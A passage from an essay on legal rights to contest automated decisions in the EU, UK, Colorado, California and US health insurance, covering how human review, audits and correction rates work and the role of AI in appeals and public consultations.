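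Lawyers have also disagreed about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, note that the answer has far-reaching consequences for people and companies. If Article 22 is only a right, a company can automate its refusals until somebody objects. If it is a prohibition, the company needs one of the three exceptions before it automates them, so the many people who never appeal are protected too.

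In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the EU's rule on automated decisions as a prohibition, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA gave her only an outline and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the woman might have had no way to get an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA wouldn't have been legally required to tell her.

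A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian customer who couldn't get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too poor. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Sending her a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

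An organisation normally has one month to tell people what it has done about their request. If it does nothing, they can complain to the regulator or go to court. The regulator can fine the organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a human took part. It applies when an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision about someone, for example in hiring, education, credit or public benefits, and that person thinks the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask for a clear explanation of what the AI did and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't provide for a review, so the person has to contest the decision through another appeal process or in court.

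In July 2026 the EU published the AI Omnibus, a law that delayed parts of the AI Act. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will not apply to uses such as hiring and benefits until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has applied since August 2026.

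The right may be hard to use before December 2027, though. The delayed sections include the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk, and a company could argue that Article 86 doesn't apply to any system until that rule takes effect. They also include the duty to tell people that a high-risk system was involved in a decision about them, so for now someone may have a right to an explanation of the AI's role but no right under the Act to be told that AI was used.

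The AI Act sets no specific fine for ignoring a request under Article 86. Member states must set penalties, and people can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems.

### Social media users and platform workers

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms stronger rights over a narrower set of decisions. They can contest a platform's decision to remove or demote a post, suspend an account or withhold advertising income. People who report a post can also object if the platform leaves it up. Platforms must give users a statement of reasons and disclose whether they used automated means.

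Article 20 gives people at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. If the complaint provides sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Small companies are generally exempt.

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the basis for outside bodies such as the Appeals Centre, which review platforms' decisions. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but aren't bound by their decisions. An outside reviewer may be more independent than the platform's own staff, but only the staff can restore a removed post. Users can still sue, and regulators can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

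The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, whether they are employees or self-employed. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Article 11 lets workers ask for an explanation of any decision an automated system made or supported, and they must get written reasons for the most serious ones, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay.

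A worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise written reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or ending its use. Staff who oversee these systems need the authority to override them, and the platform can't punish them for doing so.

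Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on the GDPR in the meantime.

### The United Kingdom's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a company no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent to leave a significant decision entirely to a computer. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health information. An automated decision about home care like Graham Crossan's would use health data, so these limits would apply in Britain.

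The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, get human intervention and contest it. The Act treats a decision as fully automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations on what that phrase covers. The Act doesn't expressly require the person who handles a complaint to have the power to reverse the decision. If the organisation doesn't act, people can complain to the data protection regulator or go to court.

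The change has more effect on people who never complain than on those who do. An EU company that automates a decision without a valid exception is breaking the law even if nobody objects, but a British company may be acting lawfully as long as safeguards are available to anyone who asks.

### Colorado and California

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, is unusually specific about the reviewer. For "meaningful human review", the reviewer must be able to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also have training, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the computer's output and not simply default to it.

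The law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies where a system's output affected the decision and was more than a trivial factor in it, even if a human had the final say. Within 30 days of a refusal, the organisation must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. People can then correct false data and ask for a review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

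Much depends on how regulators interpret that phrase. In draft rules published in August 2026, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) proposed that the organisation must prove a review unreasonable. A review would be presumed reasonable where the refusal severely and irreversibly denies a basic human need. In one example, a landlord's system counts rental violations against a tenant even though an investigation has cleared her. Running the system again wouldn't help because it lacks the investigation's outcome, so a human must look at her evidence.

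In another example, a shop's system rejects a customer for a store credit card. A reviewer checks that the system worked and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, then confirms the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence. Such a review can't help a customer with a poor score who would have repaid. It also seems to conflict with the law's requirement that a reviewer consider primary evidence.

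In a comment on the October revision of the rules, summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill asks for reasons specific enough to dispute. For example, a rejected job applicant could challenge a record showing four months' relevant experience instead of the required twelve, but can do little if the only reason given is "employment information".

The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt final rules, and consumer and industry groups want opposite changes. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, wants businesses to be able to refuse human review of some high-volume decisions. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the law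 requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. But the law also requires considering primary evidence and not defaulting to the system's output, and these duties do most to keep the review from being a formality.

Colorado's law is weakest when an organisation ignores a request. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so people can't sue under it themselves. Until 2030, the attorney general usually has to give the organisation 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Suppose an employer takes the full 30 days to explain a rejection, and the applicant asks for a review the same day. Under the August draft, the employer has 45 days to answer. If it never does and the attorney general steps in immediately, the case could reach court on day 135, probably long after somebody else has started the job.

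The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is about 800 hours a year for the whole state, though existing staff can help. According to Crenshaw, the department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust.

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that businesses must either let people opt out of an automated decision or let them appeal to a human who can overturn it, with some exceptions. The rules apply only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only when the system makes a significant decision without real human involvement.

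### Refusals by health insurers

Colorado's right to review does not apply to most refusals of medical treatment, because the law exempts health plans and health care providers subject to federal privacy rules, except when they act as employers. Patients have to rely on health insurance law instead. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reviewed these federal and state protections in May, when Congress was still considering AI legislation.

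Medicare Advantage insurers must consider each patient's circumstances, and a doctor or other suitable professional must review any refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. Federal guidance from 2024 allows algorithms to assist with these decisions but not to replace the individual assessment. The insurer must give written reasons for a refusal. If the patient appeals, someone who took no part in the refusal must reconsider it. If the insurer still refuses, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, who can order the insurer to pay. A patient who loses there can often appeal to a judge.

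Most other private plans must offer an independent external review of refusals that involve medical judgement, and the result binds the insurer. These rights predate the current concern about AI and apply however the insurer reached its decision. This helps patients because they don't have to find out whether an algorithm was involved, which an insurer may dispute for years, as UnitedHealth has.

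Some states also regulate an insurer's initial decision. California lets only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional refuse care as medically unnecessary, whatever an AI tool suggests. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review such refusals individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. But state insurance laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage or to employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves, which leaves many Americans without these protections.

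### Which laws require a reviewer who can reverse

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it guarantees | If the organisation does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | A channel; only guidance asks for a reviewer who can reverse | Regulator or court |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Applies since August 2026, with doubts until December 2027 | An explanation, but no review | Complaint to national authority |
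| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | In force | Reversal by the platform if the complaint is well founded | Regulator, outside body or court |
| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | In force | A channel; the outside body's decision isn't binding | Regulator or court |
| Platform Work Directive | Due in national law since 2 December | A review, with correction or compensation if the decision violated rights | National authority or court |
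| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | In force | A channel | Regulator or court |
| Colorado | Applies from 1 January 2027 | A reviewer who can reverse, if commercially reasonable | Attorney general only |
| California | Applies from 1 January 2027 | An opt-out or a reviewer who can reverse | State regulators |
| US health insurance appeals | In force | An outside reviewer who can reverse, for most medical refusals | Outside review, then often a court |

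### Can human review become a formality?

The usual objection to all these rights is that a law can require a human to review a decision but can't make the reviewer think about it. A reviewer who sees the computer's answer first, has little time and works for the organisation that issued the refusal may uphold almost every refusal. People who contest a decision then exercise a legal right, and perhaps feel heard, but have little chance of changing the result.

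Some laws encourage token human review even before anyone appeals. Article 22 of the GDPR and California's rules cover only decisions made without real human involvement, so a company can try to avoid them by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer suggests. Drivers accused Uber of this after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found no proof that their role was much more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

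Colorado's October draft tries to prevent the same manoeuvre by presuming that a system's output influenced a decision if the decision maker saw the output and the decision matched it. The organisation can present evidence of an independent review. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate system.

He has a point about individual cases. Suppose a system and a reviewer each make the correct yes-or-no decision 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if the reviewer never looks at the system's output. But they should disagree in about 180 of every 1,000 cases, so if the reviewer never disagreed in 1,000 cases, it would be very hard to believe that the reviewer was judging independently. (The same difficult cases may mislead both, which would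 lower the expected number of disagreements.) A single match is therefore only weak evidence that the review is a formality, and the evidence becomes much stronger over a long run of matches.

Defenders of human review reply that deadlines, records and outside tribunals can make it effective. An organisation with no deadline can always say it is still considering the matter, but a platform that must reply to a courier within two weeks breaks the rules if it doesn't, whatever the reason. A deadline can also encourage quick refusals, however, so it does more to prevent neglect than to prevent superficial review.

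Records are more useful against such a reviewer. Colorado's August draft would require organisations to record who conducted each review, when, what evidence the reviewer had and why they approved or changed the result. It would also forbid using automated systems to help with the review. If the timestamps showed one employee completing 60 reviews in an hour, a court would have evidence that she had not read them carefully. A company could still produce tidy written justifications for decisions that nobody had considered, particularly if staff ignored the ban and had a language model write them.

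An outside tribunal is the strongest of these safeguards because it doesn't depend on the organisation's willingness to admit a mistake. But Dutch courts accepted the all-or-nothing rule until 2019, and after some people won tribunal cases against Robodebt, income averaging continued for everyone else. The Platform Work Directive goes beyond single cases by requiring a platform that violates one worker's rights to act to stop its system from doing the same to others.

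## Designing appeals and consultations with real influence

Someone with a legal right to a review still has to show what was wrong with the decision, and then somebody has to correct it. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) sorts failed challenges to algorithmic decisions into five types by what the person lacks and suggests a remedy for each.

| What the person lacks | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
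| A reason | An employer rejects an applicant without saying why. | An explanation |
| Evidence | A lender cites "insufficient credit history", but the applicant can't check its records. | Access to the evidence and a way to test the system |
| A forum | A platform removes a post and offers no appeal. | A compulsory appeal route |
| Standards | Reviewers can decide however they like. | Published criteria and past decisions |
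| A remedy | A credit bureau admits a mistake but doesn't update the record. | A duty to correct it |

To get a mistake corrected, a person usually needs an explanation, access to the agency's files, published criteria, a tribunal, and someone who is required to act on the tribunal's findings. Without that last requirement, an agency could do the other four well and still leave every mistake in place.

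### Why an explanation may not be enough

Suppose a lender tells a woman that it refused her a loan because her risk score was 0.73. She now has a reason, but she can't check whether the lender used the right records, whether removing a debt that isn't hers would change her score, or how the lender treated similar applicants.

Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the 120 that had finished, the challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they got at least some evidence about the system, but in only 1 of the 11 where they got none. In four of those 11 cases, the organisation explained its decision in detail, but the challenges still failed.

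These figures probably exaggerate how much evidence helps. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, and a judge may order disclosure because a case is already strong. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is close to having a good case. Stewart accepts that the data can't show that access causes success.

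Evidence also doesn't help when the law rules out the claim. Six of the eight unsuccessful cases with access to evidence were against online platforms, which Section 230, an American law, protects from most liability for what their users post.

Most Americans whose health insurer refuses to pay can already request their claim file, meaning the notes, records and correspondence behind the refusal. According to ProPublica's *Find Out Why Health Insurance Denied Your Claim*, some patients have overturned refusals by obtaining recordings of phone calls in which company staff introduced errors into their cases. Even a perfect explanation of an algorithm wouldn't have revealed those errors. Huang and Grote argue more generally that a mistake may originate outside the model's internal logic.

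### Letting people test the system

Stewart wants people to be able to test the system that rejected their application. They would have 30 days to ask for access. They could then submit up to 50 altered versions of the application to a copy of the system and see how the score changed. In Stewart's example, an employer's software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, though Maria wouldn't automatically get the job.

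Ordinary explanations are weaker evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of an explanation implying that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. This may well be a mistake, but they prove that such oddities show only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant's case. The error could affect someone similar, and the bank's decision about her could still be right.

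They suggest telling people how far equally good models disagree about them. Suppose a bank could have trained 100 models that were equally accurate overall, and 70 of them would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve her. Whatever the right answer is, at least 30 of the models have it wrong. She has much better grounds for a review than someone whom all 100 would refuse. (This assumes that the bank's information about her is correct.)

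An organisation could make the test copy behave better than the real system, so Stewart proposes unannounced checks by regulators. Most people also won't know which details to change, so Stewart would have a standard set of tests run automatically when someone asks. I expect these automatic tests to matter more than the 50 attempts, since a person with motor neurone disease is unlikely to spend an afternoon experimenting with software.

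### A reviewer with some independence

According to Abiri, a second look is credible only if the organisation can't choose which cases the reviewer may hear, the reviewer has guaranteed access to the record, and there is a visible route from the reviewer's decision to a remedy and a change in policy. Robodebt lacked that route.

Abiri also proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rule changes that followed. Such a register would have helped people who appealed later against Robodebt decisions. It would have to leave out personal details, which is harder in an appeal about a rare disease than in one about a parking fine.

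Abiri argues that deadlines should be short and that silence shouldn't count as a refusal. An agency that misses a deadline could go further and pay for the disputed care until it answers. This would cost money whenever the appeal turned out to be weak, but it would make delay expensive for the agency as well as the applicant.

These proposals rest on legal and political theory, and Abiri doesn't test whether they make people more willing to accept decisions. They would still be worth adopting if they corrected more mistakes, which an agency can measure.

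### How often the system corrects its mistakes

A high reversal rate is good news for people who appeal, but it does nothing for those who don't. The probability that a system corrects a wrongful refusal is

correction rate = appeal rate among the wrongly refused × their reversal rate

If 10% of people who are wrongly refused appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed, then appeals correct 8% of wrongful refusals (0.10 × 0.80) and leave the other 92% in place.

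Now suppose a survey asks people whom the agency refused how likely the agency would be to correct a mistake in a case like theirs, and the average answer is 60%. That is 52 percentage points above the actual rate.

The wording of the question matters. If the survey asked wrongly refused people about their chances *if they appealed*, the correct answer would be 80%, and people who said 60% would be too pessimistic. The same person could therefore trust the system far too much while underestimating her chances on appeal.

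Felt voice needs its own questions, since neither of these two questions measures it. Someone may feel thoroughly heard and still expect to lose, so averaging all these answers would not be useful.

An agency could also close the gap by convincing everyone that it never corrects anything, so it should publish the correction rate next to the gap and try to raise that rate before lowering expectations. In this example, perfect reviewers would raise the correction rate only from 8% to 10%. If half of the wrongly refused appealed and reviewers stayed as accurate as before, the rate would rise to 40%.

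### Checking the refusals that nobody appeals

An agency can't calculate its correction rate from ordinary appeal statistics, because it doesn't know how many wrongly refused people didn't appeal. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), written by three employees of Facebook's owner, Meta, shows that appeal statistics can still reveal a missed error target. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, aims to be wrong about no more than 3% of them (30,000) and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. It has missed its target, whoever appealed and whatever happened to the other posts, unless more than 36% of the reversals were made for reasons other than error, such as goodwill.

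Few reversals prove nothing, however, so Agarwal and colleagues say that the platform also has to sample the unappealed removals.

The United States has audited denials of unemployment benefits for more than twenty years. NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025) explains that the Department of Labor reviews a random sample of the claims each state denies, with at least 150 cases a year for each of three types of denial. The audit is still running, since the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets deadlines for states to finish the 2025 cases.

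The U.S. Department of Labor calculates two error rates for denied claims. One counts all wrongful denials in the sample, and the other leaves out those the state had already corrected or reversed on appeal, according to the department's *Denied Claims Accuracy Rates Report*. Comparing the two gives a rough correction rate. In the department's 2025 specimen report for an unnamed state, 11.55% of denials on financial grounds were wrong and 10.55% were wrong and still uncorrected, so about 9% of the wrongful denials had been corrected or reversed.

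The specimen's figures may only be illustrative. Even if they are real, the sample contained 128 of these denials, so the difference amounts to one or two people. The state would need to check about 1,100 denials to measure a 9% correction rate to within 5 percentage points.

An audit should also separate wrong decisions from procedural errors. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* covers households that are denied or lose food benefits, and it counts a case as an error if the state either decided inaccurately or followed the wrong procedure. *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024*, from the same agency, lists rates from 18.4% in Idaho to 82.3% in Georgia. Because the rate combines both kinds of error, it doesn't show how many households Georgia wrongly turned away.

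### An audit that also asks people what they think

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims. Of these people, 200 appeal and 80 win, so the agency reports an appeal rate of 2% and a reversal rate of 40%. Auditors then do three things:

- They recheck the 120 refusals that the agency upheld and find that 20 were wrong.
- They recheck a random 490 of the 9,800 refusals that nobody appealed and find 45 mistakes, which suggests about 900 in total.
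- They interview the same 490 people before telling them what the recheck found.

If all 80 reversals were correct, the agency wrongly refused about 1,000 people, of whom 100 appealed and 80 won. As in the earlier example, about 10% of those wrongly refused appealed, 80% of their appeals succeeded, and about 8% of the wrongful refusals were corrected. The agency's own statistics included none of these percentages. Allowing for sampling error in the unappealed cases, the correction rate is between 6% and 11%.

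The interviews would cover whether people knew they could appeal, whether they felt anyone had considered their case, how likely they thought a correction was, and why they hadn't appealed. Because the auditors know which refusals were wrong, they can distinguish people who accept a correct refusal from people who are content with a mistaken one. An agency that looked only at satisfaction scores would count both as successes. With 45 mistakes in the sample, the interviews could reveal a common reason for not appealing but not small differences between groups.

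The agency then has to correct the 45 mistakes and look for the other 855 or so. If half of them come from one badly worded question on a form, it can search its records for everyone who answered that question.

Auditors who work only from the file will miss mistakes in it, such as a note that a man can eat without help when he can't. They may also share the agency's misreading of its own rules, so outsiders should recheck at least some of the cases. Checking doesn't improve decisions by itself, however. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5–10% of its draft decisions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often cases later came back for reconsideration.

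### How many reviewers it takes

If appeals become easier, more people will make them. Suppose an agency's automated system refuses one million people a year, 5% of them appeal and each appeal takes 30 minutes to review. That is 25,000 hours of work, or about 15 reviewers working 1,650 hours a year. If 30% appeal, the agency needs about 91 reviewers. If it keeps only the original 15, they will have about five minutes for each appeal.

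At $100,000 each, ninety-one reviewers would cost about $9 per refusal. This seems cheap for decisions about home care or medical treatment, though it might not be for deleted comments.

Stewart expects few people to use testing rights, because Americans dispute about 8 million credit records a year, equivalent to 4% of 200 million consumers. But most of those consumers presumably had nothing to dispute, so the share could be much higher among people who have just been refused.

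Reviewers may also need more than the average time for appeals that should succeed. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 e-commerce appeals. The 19 successful ones took an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2.0 for the rest. The sample is tiny and comes from one kind of business, but the difference makes sense, because a reviewer can uphold a refusal without checking much and needs a reason to reverse one. If so, rushed reviewers will uphold wrongful refusals more often than they reverse correct ones.

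### Appeals written by AI

American patients are using AI to appeal insurers' denials of coverage (Semuels, *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, 2026). *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that insists on an X-ray before an MRI scan. If a Californian regulator has already overturned such a decision, an AI tool can reuse the regulator's reasoning in the next patient's appeal. Such tools make a public register like Abiri's more valuable, because people no longer need a lawyer to find the precedents in it.

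British public bodies are struggling with the volume of AI-assisted complaints, a problem researchers call "agentic flooding". A chatbot can write a complaint in seconds, but staff can take a long time to answer it. Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary of the British newspaper's reporting, quotes a Labour Party caseworker's estimate that half of the emails the party receives involve AI in some way.

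It is harder to say how much of the increase in formal claims is due to AI:

| Type of case | Increase | What people say about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employment tribunal claims | New individual claims up 28% in April–June 2026 on a year earlier | Judges call the evidence anecdotal |
| Judicial review, where a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully | 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026, compared with 2,953 in all of 2024 | The judge in charge suspects that people without lawyers are using it |
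| Complaints to the Property Ombudsman | Up more than 50% in the first half of 2026 on the same period of 2024 | One cause among several, including housing reform |

The tribunal figures come from EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026), which also reports that about 70,000 individual claims were open at the end of June. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports a backlog of 64,000 in March, up 55% in a year. The court figures come from Guy and Tomlinson's *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (2026). Guy and Tomlinson would have expected AI to affect judicial review less than complaints that are free to make. The ombudsman figures come from Loc's *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (2026).

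Whether a surge in appeals is good or bad depends on how many succeed. If AI tools doubled the number of appeals and the reversal rate stayed the same, twice as many wronged people would win. If the reversal rate halved, no more people would win than before, and those with good cases would wait longer. Agencies should therefore track the outcomes of the extra appeals before introducing fees or stricter limits.

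They could also ask for less prose by using a form with fields for the disputed fact, the correct fact and the supporting evidence. An AI tool could fill it in within seconds, but a reviewer could read it much faster than a six-page letter. The form should also have space for anything else the person wants to say, because some people's strongest argument won't fit the fields.

### Appeals reviewed by AI

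*Reviewing the Reviewer* is itself about using language models to judge appeals. Its test data were those 27 cases, which are too few to show that the approach would be safe for medical care or benefits. Language models can also change their decisions when someone merely rewords a complaint, as the earlier experiment with American consumer complaints showed.

One cautious arrangement would let AI grant appeals but leave every rejection to a human. Suppose AI could safely grant 40% of the 300,000 appeals in the larger example, such as those where correcting a proven false entry changes the result. The agency would then need about 55 reviewers for the remaining 180,000, instead of 91 for all of them. Some people would win appeals they should have lost, so the agency would have to check a sample of the approvals. Colorado's draft rules might forbid even this arrangement, because they bar automated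 systems from helping with a review.

People's preference for human reviewers is a reason to tell them when an appeal is reviewed automatically, but it doesn't justify making someone wait three months for a person to confirm an obvious typing error.

### When the rule itself is wrong

Individual appeals can settle allocation (who gets what under the existing rules), but they are badly suited to governance (changing those rules). Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its automated checks repeatedly suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill or Brown Eyes. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) recounts that many of those suspended appealed, but the system stayed the same. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, then asked what would happen to everybody else. Facebook changed the process after the community went to the press.

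Experts interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) likewise thought individual challenges mainly help the person who brings them and are less likely to change a system. They preferred collective action, such as class actions against patterns of decisions, but considered this underexplored in EU law. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a review of disputes over AI, adds that individuals usually react to a loss they have already suffered. Public-interest groups can act for whole populations, even when the harm is too spread out for any one person to notice.

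*Collective Recourse for Generative Urban Visualizations* (2025) proposes a procedure for contesting AI-generated pictures of cities. Groups file structured reports of a problem, and once the reports pass a set threshold, the institution has to respond with a fix. The institution then tests the fix on the affected groups, citizen panels review it, and the outcome is recorded publicly. A benefits agency could use a similar procedure for complaints about an eligibility rule.

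A fixed reporting threshold can miss problems that affect small groups. If the threshold is 50 reports and 5% of affected people report a problem, the problem has to affect 1,000 people before anything happens. A rule that harms all 400 people with a rare disease would produce only 20 reports. The agency could set a lower threshold for small groups, or let an audit trigger the same process without any complaints.

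Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues also ran nine workshops with artists, LGBTQ+ people and people from racial minorities, groups that content moderation had harmed. Participants proposed more representation, better communication and more compassion. Better communication and more compassion could make users feel heard without changing the rules. Representation could give users some influence over the rules, provided their representatives had a vote or the company had to respond to them.

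### AI in public consultations

Governments can receive thousands of comments on a proposed rule, and officials may struggle to read them all. The British government has a tool called Consult that sorts responses into themes. In 2025 the government reported that Consult had produced nearly the same results as officials on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. EconoTimes reports that a department has since saved money by using the tool.

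Neither finding shows whether the responses changed any policy. Sorting responses by theme can even reduce their influence. If one respondent out of 2,000 notices that a proposal would make a common medical device illegal, that theme accounts for 0.05% of responses and may be left out of the summary. Officials need to know both the most popular opinions and the best objections, but counting responses doesn't identify the best objections.

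AI can also mediate a discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had a language model read the opinions of people in small groups and draft a statement each group might agree on. The members criticised the draft and the model revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 British participants, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups often moved closer together. The experiments show that AI can help people agree, but they don't show that agreeing gave people any power, because no government had promised to act on the statements.

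Taiwan came closer to a consultation with real influence in 2015, when its government asked the public about Uber using Polis, software that groups people by how they vote on each other's comments. The regulations included several points that had won broad support, such as insurance requirements, though the government might well have required insurance without the consultation.

To find out whether a consultation has influence, an authority could write down its draft decisions before reading the responses and later publish them alongside the final ones. Some decisions would change even without the consultation, because people often revise a draft when they return to it. To account for this, a council with 80 similar small proposals, such as where to put bus stops, could have officials reconsider all of them but read the public's comments first for only 40, chosen at random. If officials change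 14 of those 40 decisions and 6 of the others, the comments changed about 20% of the decisions. The council could then read the remaining comments before building anything, so that every response is still considered.

An authority cannot randomise a single large decision, such as a new eligibility rule, but it can still say beforehand which parts are open to change, reply to each substantial objection and record any changes it made in response. It can also let the people affected decide a limited part themselves, as the Indonesian programme did when it let villagers vote on which project to propose.
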